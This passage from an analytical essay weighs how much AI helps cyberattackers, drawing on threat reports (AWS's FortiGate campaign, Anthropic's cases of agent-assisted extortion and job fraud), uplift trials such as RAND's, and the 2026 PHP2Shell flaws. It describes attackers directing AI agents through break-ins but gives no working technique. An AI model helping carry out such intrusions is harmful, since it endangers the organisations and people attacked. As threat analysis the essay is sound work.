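| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of work | Digital | Digital |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes | Often minutes |
| Can a product contain the skill? | Yes | Yes for known weaknesses, less so for an unfamiliar network |
| Can the user hire the skill? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a method keep working? | Yes, for humiliation | Only until the owner installs a fix |
| Does AI help the defender? | Little so far | Yes, because the same models find flaws to fix |
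| Must the attacker keep control? | No, once the fake is out | Often, for hours or months |
| Harm per success | Usually one person or company | From one device to thousands of organisations |

The main differences are in the lower half of the table. A fix for a software flaw is also software, so a defender's skill spreads as easily as an attacker's if owners install the fix. Teenagers have no comparable protection against fake sexual images.

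Defenders have the same models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, set several models to work on a copy of its own systems, and every one found something worth fixing. However, a basic commercial alarm detected none of their activity. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a wider effort to use such models in public-sector defence.

Many attacks also take sustained judgement. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed penetration testers, whom organisations authorise to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Of the 159 who used AI, 87% said a person still had to step in, mostly at key decisions.

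### What less skilled attackers have done

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives the fullest account of an AI-assisted attack. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. At several organisations, the attacker then stole the complete login records.

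AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but could not repair one that failed. Using at least two commercial AI services, the attacker still produced a collection of programs that would normally suggest a well-funded team. AI helped the attacker break into many more poorly protected firewalls, but where owners had kept their systems up to date, the attacker mostly failed and moved on.

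AWS never saw this attacker work without AI. It inferred the low skill largely from notes and programs the attacker had left on an open server. More careful attackers leave less to study, so cases like this one may be over-represented in what companies publish.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one person who used a coding agent to steal data and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The person was probably not a beginner, because the agent had been given written instructions on preferred methods. The report also states that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training.

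The clearest before-and-after comparison in that report involves employment fraud. North Korean workers in the scheme had once needed extensive training, but later ones held engineering jobs at technology companies even though they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked and took records, including about 140,000 entries on people's political opinions. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but does not establish what the activist could do before using AI. Someone who directs several AI agents and checks their findings may already be a capable programmer.

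Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable, not because they were typical. None of these reports counts the unskilled people who tried and failed, so the reports show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

### What skilled attackers gained

Skilled groups mainly gained speed and scale. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from first access to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software company. A Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, used automation to keep its tools ahead of security products.

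A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and also ran a research programme that kept running while its members were away. One part of the programme identified more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company, so "skilled" here includes people at the start of their careers.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic, which investigated these campaigns, estimates that they would previously have needed teams of operators, but it had no comparison group.

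In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored how worrying each account's use of AI was. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). ITPro reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These figures describe what attackers used the AI for, not whether their attacks worked. Only 54 of the 832 attackers used AI to spread through a network they had already entered, the step where judgement matters most.

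### Trials with and without AI

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial for RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on test systems, half of them with leading chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. Much of the benefit to novices came from help with getting started. In their biology trial of chatbots from the same year, Hong and colleagues also found no significant gain in whole tasks.

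The cyber result went out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues, from the same team, gave the challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when an agent got stuck.

This resembles what happened with voice cloning, because the agents of 2026 are closer to a finished product than the chatbots of 2025 were. But the retest included no novices, and nobody was defending the systems. A novice would also have to install the agent and get it to cooperate. In the earlier trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

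*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill, working out what a program does without seeing its original code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each did one exercise with AI and one without. AI nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood the code, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained little from AI, and it sometimes misled them. The novices included students who had taken relevant courses, so many were not new to the field.

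Yu's team also ran an experiment with 40people who had practical experience of testing. The researchers matched them in pairs and gave one of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a test network. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without, an uplift ratio of about 2.5. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

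The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI. An AI agent working alone scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never reached the internal network. That was a single run with one fairly small model, so a better agent might have reached it. The result still suggests that solving RAND's challenges is weaker evidence than it looks, because each challenge had a known solution, while the testers had to decide which of many leads were worth pursuing.

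| Study | Task | Less experienced people | More experienced people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding programs | Rate up by about 98% | Little change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Easiest complete attack | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Yu and colleagues | Finding weaknesses in a network | Not tested | Average score up from 27 to 66 |
| Hack The Box contest | 36 security challenges | Weaker results | Large gains |

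IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), in the last row, describes a contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. Its result is in the opposite direction from those in the first two rows. But the contest did not assign AI agents to teams at random, so beginners who entered with AI may have differed from those who entered without it. The tools also differed. Basque's participants asked for help with one piece of code at a time, while contestants had to manage an agent, which may take experience to do well.

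### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, provided an unplanned test of how fast attackers could now move. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team worked out how to exploit them, with some help from AI. People feared that criminals would take over huge numbers of websites before the owners could install the fix.

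Attackers did move fast. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix came out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and Japanese banks had gone offline. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). A day later, operators of a Mirai network had joined in, still without a confirmed success, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026).

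Confirmed break-ins followed within days. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls and attributes the attacks to hackers linked to China. These hackers were probably not novices. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By 30 October, Whittaker judged that the feared wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted".

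Later coverage did not settle how serious the danger had been. In November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) ran under a headline about an attack that "ravages servers", which the confirmed cases hardly support. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

The argument that warnings prevented the harm is stronger here than it was for deepfakes in 2020, because *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes server owners around the world installing the fix. But the fix can't be the whole explanation, because many servers ran outdated versions of PHP and were not compromised in large numbers either. The difficulty of the attack probably mattered as well.

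The episode is better evidence about experts than about novices. AI helped specialists turn bugs that others had dismissed into a working attack. We can't tell from the millions of attempts how many people made them, how skilled those people were, or whether they used AI.

### Three checkable claims

The table puts three claims about cyber uplift in the same form as the deepfake forecasts.

| Actor | Task | By when | Measure | Present evidence |
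| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person or small group of limited skill, using AI | Break into at least 500 poorly protected devices in one campaign | End of 2026 | An investigation of the attacker's records | Already true, if AWS judged the skill correctly |
| Novices with AI agents | Complete an attack on an actively defended test network at least twice as often as novices with ready-made tools and the internet | End of 2027 | A randomised trial | Undecided, because nobody has published such a trial |
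| Attackers without specialist skill, using AI | Break into at least 10,000 systems within 30 days of the announcement of a flaw | End of 2027 | Scans for compromised systems, and evidence of who attacked them | No confirmed case, and the PHP flaws did not provide one |

A forecaster would deserve no credit for the first claim, because AWS had published its findings before anyone wrote it down. The second claim matters most for policy. It is plausible because the agents succeeded on RAND's undefended challenges, but AWS's attacker failed against the better-protected systems. To check the third, investigators would have to identify the attackers, which is often harder than counting the victims.

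### Floor or ceiling?

In Yu's experiment, experienced testers with AI were far more likely to reach the internal network than those without it, but the best score came from a person without AI. AI therefore helped some experienced testers succeed where they would otherwise have failed, but it did not enable them to do anything that no expert had managed before.

If computer attacks follow the pattern of deepfakes, AI should help unskilled attackers first where a product does the whole job and a crude result is good enough. Sexual deepfakes met both conditions, and break-ins to neglected devices now nearly do. Where an attack needs sustained judgement, organised groups should gain more than lone beginners, as fraud gangs did with deepfakes. The threat reports broadly fit both expectations, although they cover only selected cases.

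The deepfake record is probably a poor guide to how much AI will help expert attackers. A fake can't be better than indistinguishable from the real thing, which limited what AI could add to the work of an artist like Ume. Attackers have no such limit, since they can always look for another flaw or another victim. The Chinese-speaking group's possible new flaws and the PHP research both suggest that AI is also increasing what experts can do. An expert's new attack can become a product for beginners, as face-swapping did, unless the owners of vulnerable systems install the fix first.
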